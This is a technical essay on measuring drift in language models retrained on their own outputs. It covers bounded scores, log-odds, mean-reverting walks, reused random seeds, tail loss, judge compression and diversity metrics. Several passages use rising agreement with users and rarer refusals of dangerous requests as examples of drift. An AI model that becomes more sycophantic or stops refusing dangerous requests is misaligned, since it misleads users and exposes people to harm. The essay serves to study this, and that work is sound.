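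### Scores with a ceiling, and log-odds without one

When a trait is scored from 0 to 100, a claim of drift without limit can mean at most that the score will keep rising until it reaches 100. That would still be alarming for a trait such as agreeableness.

The ends of the scale also rule out the simplest kind of endless wandering, in which a score's steps average zero whatever happened before. If such a score starts at 50, the expected squares of its steps over the whole run add up to at most 2,500, the square of the distance to either end. Steps of 1.5 points add 2.25 to this sum in each generation, so they can continue for at most about 1,100 generations. After that the steps have to shrink, and the score settles.

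A plateau near the top of a scale may not mean that drift has nearly stopped. Suppose the share of answers that agree with the user rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The second rise is only a tenth of the first in percentage points, but the log-odds rise by almost the same amount each time.

| Rate of agreement | Rise in percentage points | Answers that disagree | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
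|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 1 in 10 | 2.20 | – |
| 99% | 9 | 1 in 100 | 4.60 | 2.40 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.31 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 | 2.30 |

A filter that multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the same factor in each round raises the log-odds by the same amount each time. Sharpened sampling raises them more steeply because it multiplies the log-odds. In both cases, the behaviour's rate flattens out while its log-odds keep rising.

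Which scale matters depends on the use. A person who asks for one opinion will hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%. But if the exceptions are the times a model refuses a dangerous request, the same change makes those refusals ten times rarer, which matters a great deal.

Measuring in log-odds does not turn every plateau into steady movement. If the rate levels off at 80%, the log-odds level off too, at 1.39. Log-odds can keep moving while the rate levels off only if the rate is approaching 0% or 100%. Even then, a finite sample can end the movement. At a rate of 99.9%, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions, which would leave a filter nothing to reject.

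### Steps that keep their size, and a pull too weak to stop them

For the centre to move without limit, two conditions have to hold. The steps must not shrink, or must shrink so slowly that they still add up to infinity, and nothing may pull the centre back strongly enough. A simple model shows how much pull is enough. Let $D_k$ be the displacement after $k$ generations, $a$ the share of it that something undoes in each generation, $b$ a steady push, and $\varepsilon_k$ a random step of typical size $s$:

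$$D_{k+1} = (1-a)\,D_k + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Take $a=0.05$ and no push. The variance of the displacement, $v$, shrinks by a factor of $0.95^2$ in each generation and gains $s^2$ from the new step. It stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

$$v = 0.95^2\,v + s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{s^2}{0.0975} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sqrt{v} \approx 3.2s$$

The centre keeps moving, but it typically stays within a few steps of its starting point. Without the pull, its typical distance from that point would reach the same size after about ten generations and keep growing, because the spread of a free random walk grows as the square root of time. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, plots both kinds of path side by side.

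With a push, the average displacement settles at $b/a$, where the pull undoes as much as the push adds. For a pull of 5%, this is 20 times the push. Human data that supply the pull also dilute the push, which makes the displacement slightly smaller. The table shows the average displacement, plus or minus its typical variation between runs, for a push half as large as the random step.

| | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 10,000 |
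|---|---|---|---|
| No push, no pull | 0 ± 3.2s | 0 ± 10s | 0 ± 100s |
| No push, 5% pull | 0 ± 2.6s | 0 ± 3.2s | 0 ± 3.2s |
| Push of 0.5s, no pull | 5s ± 3.2s | 50s ± 10s | 5,000s ± 100s |
| Push of 0.5s, 5% pull | 4.0s ± 2.6s | 9.9s ± 3.2s | 10s ± 3.2s |

In the agreeableness example, with 100 outputs per generation and a spread that stays at 15, $s$ is 1.5 points. A 5% pull alone would typically keep the centre within 4.8 points of 50. Adding a push of 0.75 points would move the centre to about 65 and hold it there. Roe and colleagues would count this 15-point rise as amplification, even though it has a limit.

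Researchers have used equations of this form for other kinds of drift. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) models how AI agents depart from agreed rules as they work, using a natural drift rate, a recovery rate and random noise. Expected drift settles at the natural drift rate divided by the recovery rate. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies how a model's answers move away from those of a reference model in long conversations. This divergence fluctuated around a bounded level, although it was usually expected to grow with every turn, and the paper's equation includes a restoring force to account for that. The result shows that people can easily assume growth when they leave out the restoring force, but it is not evidence about self-training, because a conversation does not change a model's weights.

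Any pull that undoes a constant share of the displacement is enough to limit drift, however small the share. At 1% the spread of the random walk settles at $7.1s$, and at 0.1% it settles at $22s$. A pull of constant size may not be enough, because it does not strengthen with distance. If it takes back 0.5 points per generation while the push adds 0.75, the centre moves a quarter of a point each generation until it reaches the end of the scale. A pull that fades may also fail. If it undoes $1/k$ of the displacement in generation $k$ and the random steps keep their size, the spread after many generations is about $s\sqrt{k/3}$, which grows without limit.

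### Random steps that repeat

The square root in the free walk also depends on each random step being independent of the ones before. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a common setting breaks this assumption. Text-generating software takes its random draws from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting a single seed for a whole batch gives every prompt the same draws. If the experimenter reuses that seed in the next generation, the same draws are repeated. Training makes the tokens chosen by chance in one generation more probable, and the repeated draws then favour those tokens again.

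The small model StableLM-2-1.6B lost diversity rapidly only when the whole batch shared one random seed and that seed was reused in every generation. The share of distinct four-word sequences then fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It ended at 0.95 when the batch shared a seed that changed each generation, and it stayed above 0.99 when every prompt had its own seed, even if those seeds were reused in every generation.

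In the displacement model, an error that repeats exactly adds up to $ks$ after $k$ generations instead of $s\sqrt{k}$, so ten generations move the centre by $10s$ instead of $3.2s$. The direction is still random, because it depends on the seed. Liu and Han measured repeated phrases rather than behavioural traits, but the same problem could affect a test for directed drift. Ten runs might all drift the same way if they share a seed but scatter if their seeds differ.

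### A published argument for unbounded drift, and its revision

In January 2026 Hector Zenil, of King's College London, published an argument that self-training cannot lead to ever-growing intelligence. He described two ways a self-training loop can fail as the share of outside data approaches zero. The first is entropy decay, the loss of variety through finite sampling. The second is a drift of the model's mean away from the true mean. His account of this second failure comes closest to a proof that behaviour drifts without limit.

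The derivation starts from a training set in which a share $\alpha_t$ comes from the real distribution, with mean $\mu_P$, and the rest from the current model, with mean $\mu_t$. The next model learns the mean of that mixture with some error $\xi_t$:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t + \alpha_t\,\mu_P + \xi_t$$

This is the pull-back model, with outside data providing the pull. As $\alpha_t$ goes to zero, the pull disappears and the equation approaches that of a free random walk, whose variance grows in proportion to time. Zenil concluded that the squared error "diverges or follows a random walk bounded only by the support diameter". The support is the set of possible outputs, and its diameter is the greatest distance between any two of them.

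A behavioural score from 0 to 100 has a diameter of 100 points, so its squared error cannot diverge. On a scale with no ends, the squared error does diverge if the errors keep a constant size. But entropy decay shrinks the sampling errors, so only noise from the training process could keep the walk going, and even then the walk would have no preferred direction.

A later version called the impossibility result conditional and stated that it did not cover loops with a lasting supply of outside information. According to Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, a blog post nevertheless presented the result as a proof that language models cannot improve themselves.

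In September 2026 Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim withdrew the strong form in a revision titled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They begin with a loop that has unlimited samples and perfect fitting. If $P$ is the real distribution and $Q_t$ the model's, then

$$Q_{t+1}-P = (1-\alpha_t)\,(Q_t-P)$$

With no outside data, $\alpha_t$ is zero and the next model is identical to the last. Perfect self-imitation therefore causes neither collapse nor drift, but it also leaves any error in the first model uncorrected.

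Outside data can remove that error even if their share shrinks toward zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half the error never goes away, but the error doesn't grow in either case.

Finite samples add noise, so the revision gives a second example in which the share shrinks as before but the sample size grows as 4, 9, 16 and so on. The error still goes to zero, which contradicts the January claim that a vanishing share must cause collapse. But the number of outside examples grows even as their share shrinks, from two in the first generation to 100 in the generation where they make up 1% of a 10,000-item sample. When the sample size is fixed, the number shrinks with the share, and the pull from outside data does fail.

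The last step covers finite resampling with no outside data. In that case, chance eventually eliminates all but one category unless the samples grow fast enough. The January paper's conclusion that variety is lost therefore holds, at least on average. Drift stops once only one category remains, and chance determines which one.

Drift can continue without limit only if the training noise never fades, nothing pulls the quantity back strongly enough to contain it, and the quantity has no upper or lower bound. None of these conditions pushes the quantity in a particular direction. As the revision points out, though, filtering or reweighting the training data changes the distribution that the next model learns to reproduce, which could start a steady movement in one direction.

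### What the evidence would have to include

Anyone who claims unlimited drift has to name the quantity that grows. If a behaviour's rate is near 100%, a claim that its log-odds keep growing requires enough outputs to count the exceptions. At a rate of 99.99%, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no exceptions.

A claim of drift without limit requires separate runs, each with its own seed. It also requires results for each run as well as the average, because an average can hide or exaggerate drift.

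The claim also needs evidence that the pull is absent. A rising curve from one starting point does not provide this, and comparing two starting points is more informative. Suppose one loop begins at 50 and another at 80, under the same rules. If each generation undoes 5% of the displacement, the average gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 18 in ten generations, however strong the push is. If nothing pulls the centre back, the average gap stays at 30. A widening gap would mean that displacement grows faster the larger it is, as the log-odds do at a low temperature.

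A short experiment can still miss a weak pull back toward the starting point. With a push of 0.75 points per generation, the centre moves 7.5 points in ten generations if nothing opposes it and 7.2 if a pull undoes 1% of the displacement each generation. No experiment runs forever, so a claim of drift without limit also needs evidence of a cause that would keep acting. A filter needs variety to act on, so researchers must measure the spread of the outputs and identify what renews it. For a push that does not need variety, such as a cue in a teacher model's prompt, they must show that the cue still changes the answers of a model that has already learned from it.

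## How losing the tail of a skewed score moves its average

Narrowing can move the average of a skewed score in the same direction in every run, even without a steady push that way. A score is skewed when most outputs lie near one end of the scale and a few trail off towards the other. Those few outputs strongly affect the average, so losing them moves it even if the typical output hardly changes. The extreme case is a behaviour that is either present or absent, where narrowing always moves the average unless the rate is 50%.

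### How skewed real scores are

Toxicity scores have a very long tail. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) had small open models continue prompts and scored the results with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 0.0027, while the worst tenth of its outputs averaged 0.0206. That tenth therefore accounted for about 76% of the total score. Removing those outputs would lower the model's average toxicity by 73%.

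The share of outputs that score above a threshold can be even more sensitive to losing the tail than the average is. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Losing the highest-scoring 5% of outputs would cut that share to zero without changing the other 95%.

The length of answers is skewed too. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chats. On average, the longest tenth of the answers to a prompt made up 35.7% of the total length of all its answers. Without that tenth, the average answer would be 29% shorter. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the median length of several answers when training a model to predict length, because a few very long answers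 can distort an average so much.

Models with the same error rate can have tails of different lengths. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the severity of factual errors by 21 models on a scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. In the upper part of the scale, with each extra point of severity, errors at least that severe became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Losing the worst errors would probably lower DeepSeek's average severity more than Ministral's.

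### A log-normal example

A score is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Take a log-normal score with a median of 1 whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is

$$e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$$

The top tenth of this distribution holds 39% of the total, close to the figure for answer lengths. The log-normal is only a convenient approximation of real data, though. In the scheduling study, it fitted the lengths adequately for 60% of prompts, while a related curve with a heavier tail did so for 93%. *ServeGen* (2025), which analyses traffic from commercial language models, found that an exponential curve described output lengths best. That curve is also skewed, and losing its top 5% would lower its mean by 16%.

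Now suppose that a loop removes the top 5% of the log-normal outputs, which are those scoring above 5.18, and changes nothing else. If a share $\alpha$ of the outputs holds a share $w$ of the total score, removing them multiplies the mean by

$$\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

The top 5% of outputs account for 26% of the total score, so removing them multiplies the mean by 0.74/0.95, or 0.78. This lowers the mean by 22%, to 1.29. The median falls by only 6%, to 0.94, because the new middle output ranks only slightly below the old one.

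Contraction can also narrow the whole distribution without cutting anything off. Halving the standard deviation of the score's logarithm lowers the mean by 31%, to 1.13, and leaves the median at 1. In its summary of earlier theory, *SynthSentry* (2026) describes the tail as truncated rather than evenly weakened, which is closer to cutting off the tail than to narrowing the whole distribution.

| Change to the outputs | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | 99th percentile |
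|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 10.2 |
| Top 5% removed | 1.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 4.8 |
| Log standard deviation halved | 1.13 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 3.2 |
| Every score multiplied by 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.53 | 8.0 |

If the score measures toxicity, every output in the last row has become milder. Yet the mean is the same as in the second row, where 95% of the outputs haven't changed.

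Published averages can be ambiguous in this way. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the language model Gopher, gives an average toxicity of 0.1 for the training text and 0.08 for text the model wrote without a prompt. The lower average could mean that Gopher was generally milder than its training text, or that it reproduced the ordinary text faithfully but missed some of the most toxic.

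### Why the average moves the same way in every run

Losing the long tail of a skewed score moves the average away from that tail, so the average falls if the tail is at the top and rises if it is at the bottom. Truncated sampling removes unlikely outputs in every run, whatever the random seed. If the long tail is at the top, ten runs will therefore all show a lower average, even though nothing in the loop favours low scores as such. Agreement between runs is good evidence against undirected wandering, but it does not rule out tail loss.

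Exact sampling gives less uniform results across runs, because a rare kind of output dies out in some runs and tends to become more common in the rest. But if a severe kind of output has one expected copy in the first sample, the extinction formula of Benati and colleagues gives a 37% chance that it will vanish from all five runs of an experiment within ten generations. The resulting falls in the average score could easily be mistaken for a systematic push toward milder outputs.

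Whether the average rises or falls also depends on whether the high-scoring outputs are the unlikely ones. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) reports that when two early models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL, continued story prompts, toxic tokens tended to be among the least likely, so lowering the temperature reduced toxicity. On another set of prompts, toxic tokens were among the more likely ones, and lowering the temperature increased it. GPT-2 also spread its probability more evenly over tokens than its training text did, which made the rare toxic ones more likely to appear. Gaining a tail of high scores in this way raises the average for the same reason that losing one lowers it.

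The direction in which an average moves can rule out tail loss as the cause. In the preference-training loop of Ren and colleagues, answers grew much longer. Answer lengths have their long tail at the top, so losing it would have made the average answer shorter. Losing the shortest 5% of answers could have raised the average by at most 5.3%, because the remaining 95% cannot have a greater total length than the full set. A large increase in length therefore needs another cause.

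### How far contraction can move the average

The mode, or most common value, of the log-normal score is 0.37. If the outputs contract onto the mode, the mean also ends at 0.37, so it can fall by at most 1.28, the distance from mean to mode.

Sharpening shows how it gets there. If we apply the temperature formula to the whole log-normal curve, the result is another log-normal curve with the same mode. For a temperature $T$, its mean and median are

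$$\text{mean} = e^{\frac{3}{2}T-1}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{T-1}$$

With a temperature of 0.9 in each generation, $T$ becomes $0.9^k$ after $k$ generations. The mean falls by 0.23 in the first generation and by 0.04 in the tenth, when it reaches 0.62. By then the median has fallen from 1 to 0.52. Strong contraction onto a low mode can therefore move the median a long way, unlike light trimming of the tail.

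A filter that discards the top 5% of outputs in every generation can lower the mean past the original mode, which sharpening cannot do. Each round cuts from what the last one left, so after ten rounds only the lowest 60% of the original outputs remain. If each model copies its training set perfectly, the mean is then 0.62, the same as with the low temperature, so the final mean of a ten-generation experiment would not distinguish the two. After 50 generations, sharpening would have brought the mean to 0.37 and the filter would have brought it to 0.16. An average below the original mode is therefore evidence that something other than sharpening is lowering the scores, in this case selection against high scores.

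In any distribution with a single peak, the mode lies within $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, standard deviations of the mean. If a score with a standard deviation of 15 points contracted onto its mode, its average could therefore move by up to 26 points, which is more than the 15-point rise that Roe and colleagues count as amplification.

Suppose most of a model's answers score close to 100 for some trait, while the rest trail off exponentially below that, giving an average of 80. Losing the lowest 5% of answers raises the average by only about three points. Raising it by 15 points would require the spread to shrink by three quarters, and shrinking the spread to zero would raise it by 20. Contraction could be mistaken for amplification here, but it could not raise the average above 100.

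This bound assumes that the outputs gather at the most common score. They may gather elsewhere if the most likely individual answers have a different score, or if answers survive by chance.

### When real movement looks like tail loss

The opposite mistake is to dismiss any change in a skewed score's average as tail loss. If every answer has shifted, as in the last row of the table, this means missing the change in behaviour that the experiment was meant to detect. Tail loss and a shift in every answer can also happen together, so evidence that the tail has shrunk does not rule out other changes.

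The median and quartiles are a good first check for telling tail loss from a general shift in scores. Removing the top 5% of scores lowers the median by 6%, while multiplying every score by 0.78 lowers it by 22%. The lower quartile separates the two cases better, falling by 4% after the cut and 22% after the general shift. If the mean changes while the middle of the distribution barely moves, that is strong evidence of tail loss. A change in the median is weaker evidence of a general shift, because sharpening can also change it.

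Outputs beyond the old range are also evidence against tail loss, which only removes outputs. The two samples must be the same size, because a larger sample usually contains more extreme values. This check is less useful near the end of a scale. If some of the first model's answers score the maximum of 100, later answers cannot score higher, even if they express the trait more strongly. The text may still show a change that the score does not, like the new kinds of sequence that Shumailov and colleagues found in their retrained model's output.

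A more direct check is to remove scores above the same cutoff from both generations and compare the averages again. In the log-normal example, removing scores above 5.18 lowers the first generation's mean to 1.29, the same as the second's, so the fall disappears. If every score had instead been multiplied by 0.78, the same cutoff would give means of 1.29 and 1.08, a fall of 16%.

The cut-off must be a fixed score, not a fixed share of the outputs. Dropping the top 10% of each generation leaves means of 1.12 and 1.01, an apparent fall of 10%, even though the generations differ only in the missing tail. This happens because the second generation has already lost its highest scores, so dropping another 10% removes scores in a range that remains in the first generation.

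Trimming the high scores can also reveal that the distribution has narrowed from both sides. When the log standard deviation halves, the overall mean falls from 1.65 to 1.13, but the mean among outputs scoring below 2 rises from 0.83 to 1.00. Low scores have moved up and high scores have moved down, as we would expect if the outputs were gathering around the median.

### Judges that compress the extremes

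Researchers often use a language model as the judge, and some of these judges avoid extreme scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies that found scores compressed towards the middle of the scale. Wang's human raters used the severe end of the scale more fully than the model judges did. In the human scores, 85 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different tails, compared with 31 in the judges' scores.

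LLM judges compress scores in some cases but not others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 judges with human graders on 977 Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human graders and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that gap arises from sorting the essays by imperfect human marks. A check that avoided this problem found compression on two of four sets of English essays, none on the third and the reverse on the fourth. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 81% of one judge's scores were either 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, compared with 39% of another's.

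A judge that always compresses scores the same way cannot create a trend if the outputs haven't changed, but it can make a real trend look smaller. Suppose the scores outputs deserve are log-normal, and a judge gives a 5 to every output that deserves 5 or more. Losing the top 5% of outputs then lowers the average score from 1.47 to 1.28, a fall of 13% instead of the 22% it would be without the cap.

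Such a ceiling can also make a real shift in a model's answers look like narrowing. As the worst answers get worse, more of them score close to the maximum, so the scores bunch together even though the answers have not become more alike. Zhou found this bunching in Detoxify's scores for another model, Mistral-Nemo, and removed the distortion by converting the probabilities to log-odds. This conversion spreads out scores near the top, but it cannot separate answers with identical scores.

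Coarse scoring weakens the median as a check. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a judge scoring 2,100 responses for alignment used only ten different values, and more than four fifths of the scores were 20 or 30. Many answers can therefore move from 30 to 20 before the median changes, and then it jumps by ten points. The paper relied on the change in the mean because a rate with its threshold at 30 depended almost entirely on how often the judge chose one number.

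Changing the judge can create a trend by itself. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points. If an experimenter updated the judge halfway through a loop, a similar fall could appear in every run, in the median as well as the mean. Scoring the saved outputs of all generations with one version of the judge avoids this.

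## Measuring narrowing and movement separately

A single figure for how much a model's scores have changed combines movement and narrowing. Suppose one loop shifts a bell curve by 0.32 standard deviations, while another keeps the centre fixed and cuts the spread to 60% of its starting value. The Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.32σ in both cases. *Beyond the pooled mean*, a meta-analysis of research on attentional focus, uses this distance because it detects differences in spread that comparing averages would miss. The distance alone does not show whether the scores have moved or narrowed.

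### Distances that split into parts

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance, used in the bell-curve theorem, is more useful here because for two bell curves it has separate terms for the means and the standard deviations. If a loop raises the mean by 0.8σ and reduces the standard deviation from σ to 0.6σ, the squared distance is 0.64σ² for the movement plus 0.16σ² for the narrowing.

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly. Schefzik, Flesch and Goncalves (2021), in *Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR*, split the distance into parts for mean, variance and shape:

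$$W_2^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2 + 2\sigma_0\sigma_1(1-\rho)$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between matching quantiles of the two distributions, so the last term is zero when they have the same shape. When a skewed score loses its tail, its average falls, and this still counts as movement.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence splits too. For an original bell curve $P_0$ and a later one $P_1$, it is

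$$KL(P_0\,\|\,P_1) = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \left[\ln\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma_1^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

The first term depends on the movement, and the bracket depends only on the spreads. Swapping the two curves changes the values, because the movement is then divided by the original variance.

| Measure, for a shift of 0.8σ and a spread of 0.6σ | Movement | Narrowing | Movement's share |
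|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Wasserstein-2 distance, in units of σ² | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Divergence with the original curve first | 0.89 | 0.38 | 70% |
| Divergence with the later curve first | 0.32 | 0.19 | 63% |

A statement that movement accounts for most of a change therefore needs to name the measure.

Researchers often convert each output into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content or style. They can then fit a bell curve in many dimensions, with a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the outputs vary in each direction. The squared Fréchet distance between two such curves is

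$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1-2\left(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second part can grow without any narrowing. If the outputs have standard deviations of 2 and 1 in two directions, and these swap places, that part equals 2 although the total variance is unchanged. The total variance, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$, is a simple check. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a similar form in many dimensions: its movement term becomes $\tfrac12(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_1^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, and the rest again depends only on the covariance matrices.

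*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes each generation of code-writing models by such a mean vector and covariance matrix. It also measures how far the main directions of variation overlap from one generation to the next. That overlap stays at its maximum of 1 if the centre moves, or if the outputs narrow equally in every direction, so it cannot replace the mean and the total variance.

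### The starting spread as the unit

Researchers often report a change as an effect size, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. A shift of 0.2 gives an effect size of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1, and an effect size of 2 if it is 0.1. When a training loop narrows a model's outputs, dividing by the current standard deviation makes the same movement look increasingly large.

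Suppose the centre moves by 0.2 of the original spread (three points in the agreeableness example) in the first generation and then stops, while the spread shrinks by 10% per generation. The total displacement divided by the current spread is 0.57 after ten generations, 1.6 after 20 and 14 after 40. A graph of these figures would show drift accelerating without limit, even though the model's typical answer has not changed since the first generation.

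Dividing by the original spread avoids this. Averaging the original and current variances before dividing limits the error, keeping the effect size for the 0.2 shift to at most 0.28. The divergence with the original curve first has the same problem as the effect size, because its movement term divides by the current variance. For a shift of 0.2, that term rises from 0.02 to 2 as the spread falls from 1 to 0.1.

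The same problem affects tests of how easily someone can tell two generations apart. If their means differ by 0.2 and both have a spread of 1, the best possible guess about which one wrote an answer is right 54% of the time. If both have a spread of 0.1 instead, it is right 84% of the time. Generations may therefore become easier to tell apart only because their spreads have shrunk, even if the difference between their means is unchanged.

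### Comparing whole distributions

A shift function compares two distributions one quantile at a time. *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces*, a study of brain responses, plots the difference between older and younger people at each decile, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and repeatedly resamples the data to put an interval around each difference. For a loop that moves the centre up by 0.8σ and cuts the spread to 0.6σ, the 10th percentile rises by 1.31σ, the median by 0.80σ and the 90th percentile by 0.29σ.

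Pure movement gives a flat line, a change in spread gives a slope, and any bend means the shape has changed. *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* aligns the two means before plotting, so only differences in spread and shape remain. But nine deciles are too few to detect tail loss. Losing the top 1% of outputs barely moves the 90th percentile, so the plot also needs the 95th and 99th percentiles, and enough outputs to estimate them.

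Mark Handcock and Martina Morris developed a related approach called relative distribution methods. It replaces each later score with its rank among the original scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly, with a quarter of the later outputs in each quarter of the original distribution. To separate changes in location from changes in shape, the analyst shifts the original distribution to the new median without changing its shape and compares it with the later scores.

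| Quarter of the original scores | No change | Movement only | Narrowing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 7% | 13% | 1% |
| Second | 25% | 14% | 37% | 8% |
| Third | 25% | 24% | 37% | 33% |
| Highest | 25% | 55% | 13% | 58% |

The last column alone looks like little more than a strong upward movement. The narrowing becomes visible after the medians are aligned, because the middle half of the original distribution then holds 74% of the later outputs. Handcock and Morris summarise this part with a polarisation index. If $R$ is a later output's rank after the alignment, the index is

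$$4\,\mathbb{E}\left|R-\tfrac12\right|-1$$

This measure is 0 when the spread is unchanged, −1 when every output is at the median, and positive when outputs have moved towards the extremes. Here it is −0.31.

These methods make few assumptions about the shape of the distributions. This matters because, as *Relative density clouds* points out, there may be no summary index that can describe the difference between two complicated distributions. But once every output scores above the original maximum, all the ranks are 1, and they stay at 1 however much further the scores rise. Ranks are therefore unsuitable for testing whether drift has a limit.

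### Measures of variety

Many outputs have no natural score, so researchers count different words, phrases or kinds of answer instead. If the categories have shares $p_i$, one family of measures gives the effective number of categories:

$$N_\alpha = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The logarithm of $N_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$. At order 0, $N_\alpha$ is the number of categories that appear. As the order approaches 1, the logarithm of $N_\alpha$ approaches Shannon entropy. At order 2, $N_\alpha$ is one divided by the chance that two random outputs fall in the same category. Higher orders give more weight to common categories.

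Variety can fall when measured at one order and rise at another. Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and 50 others 1% of the time each, and a later model gives 20 answers equally often. The number of answers falls from 51 to 20, but the effective number at order 2 rises from 3.9 to 20.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) reports this pattern in GPT-2 after nine generations of training on its own unsharpened text. In samples of 13,000 words, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, yet its effective number of words at order 2 was almost twice as high. This number rose mainly because function words such as "the" had become less dominant. In samples of up to 1,000 words, however, the last model used more distinct words than the first.

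Sampling settings can reverse a result. Srivastava measures every model with the same sampling settings, whatever settings produced its training data. Even so, one small Qwen model appeared to gain variety at order 2 in a loop with truncated sampling. Its default configuration penalised repeated words, and when Srivastava removed the penalty, the model showed a loss of variety instead.

Pooling answers to different prompts can hide narrowing too. Srivastava tested a Qwen model on 200 fixed passages at a temperature of 0.1. The model was effectively choosing among about 1.1 tokens at each point, but the figure rose to about 50 when pooled over all the passages. So a model can give nearly the same answer every time to any one question while its answers as a whole look varied. Detecting this requires comparing several answers to each prompt.

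The branching factor measures variety along the text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the model's entropy averaged over the length of the output, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If a model has four equally likely choices at half of its steps and only one at the others, the branching factor is 2. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates it from $M$ sampled outputs. For long outputs, the formula is

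$$B \approx \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\log P(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}\right)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $y_i$ and $x$ is the prompt. This measures choice among tokens, not among behaviours. A model that has found many new ways to agree with the user will have a higher branching factor. This is the measure behind the early rise in unpredictability that Roe and colleagues saw under preference training.

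Precision and recall measure the overlap between two sets of outputs. With the first generation as the reference, precision is the share of later outputs that fall within the range of the original ones, and recall is the share of original outputs that fall within the range of the later ones. If the range of a bell curve is two standard deviations either side of its centre, the figures are as follows:

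| Change from the original outputs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Spread falls to 0.6σ | 99.9% | 77% |
| Centre moves by 0.8σ | 88% | 88% |
| Both | 98% | 63% |

Narrowing alone lowers recall but not precision, while movement alone lowers both. High precision doesn't rule out drift, because a narrower curve can move and still fit inside the old range. When narrowing and movement happen together, precision is higher than at the start even though the centre has moved by 0.8σ.

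### Following one trait along a fixed axis

Measuring which way a behaviour has moved requires a scale that stays the same in every generation, because measures of variety do not show direction. A judge or a trait classifier provides such a scale if its version and instructions do not change.

An axis can also come from inside the model. Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers average them over responses that show a trait, subtract the average over responses that do not, and use the result as the direction of that trait, $v$. If $h_k$ is the average activation in generation $k$ on a fixed set of prompts, the movement along the axis is

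$$\frac{v\cdot(h_k-h_0)}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that such readings are sensitive but not specific. Fine-tuning a model on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice, even though the correct advice had not made the model's answers more self-interested. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random seed differed by up to about 20% of the full harmful-advice effect. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars that account only for variation in prompts would be far too narrow.

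Some measures called "drift" have no direction at all. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, averages the following quantity over recent generations:

$$\frac{\lVert z_g-z_{g-1}\rVert^2}{\lVert z_{g-1}\rVert^2}$$

where $z_g$ is the model's average internal representation of fixed examples in generation $g$. This is the size of the latest step. Ten equal steps could carry a model ten step lengths away in a straight line, about three on a random walk, or back to where it started, and this measure would be nearly the same in all three cases.

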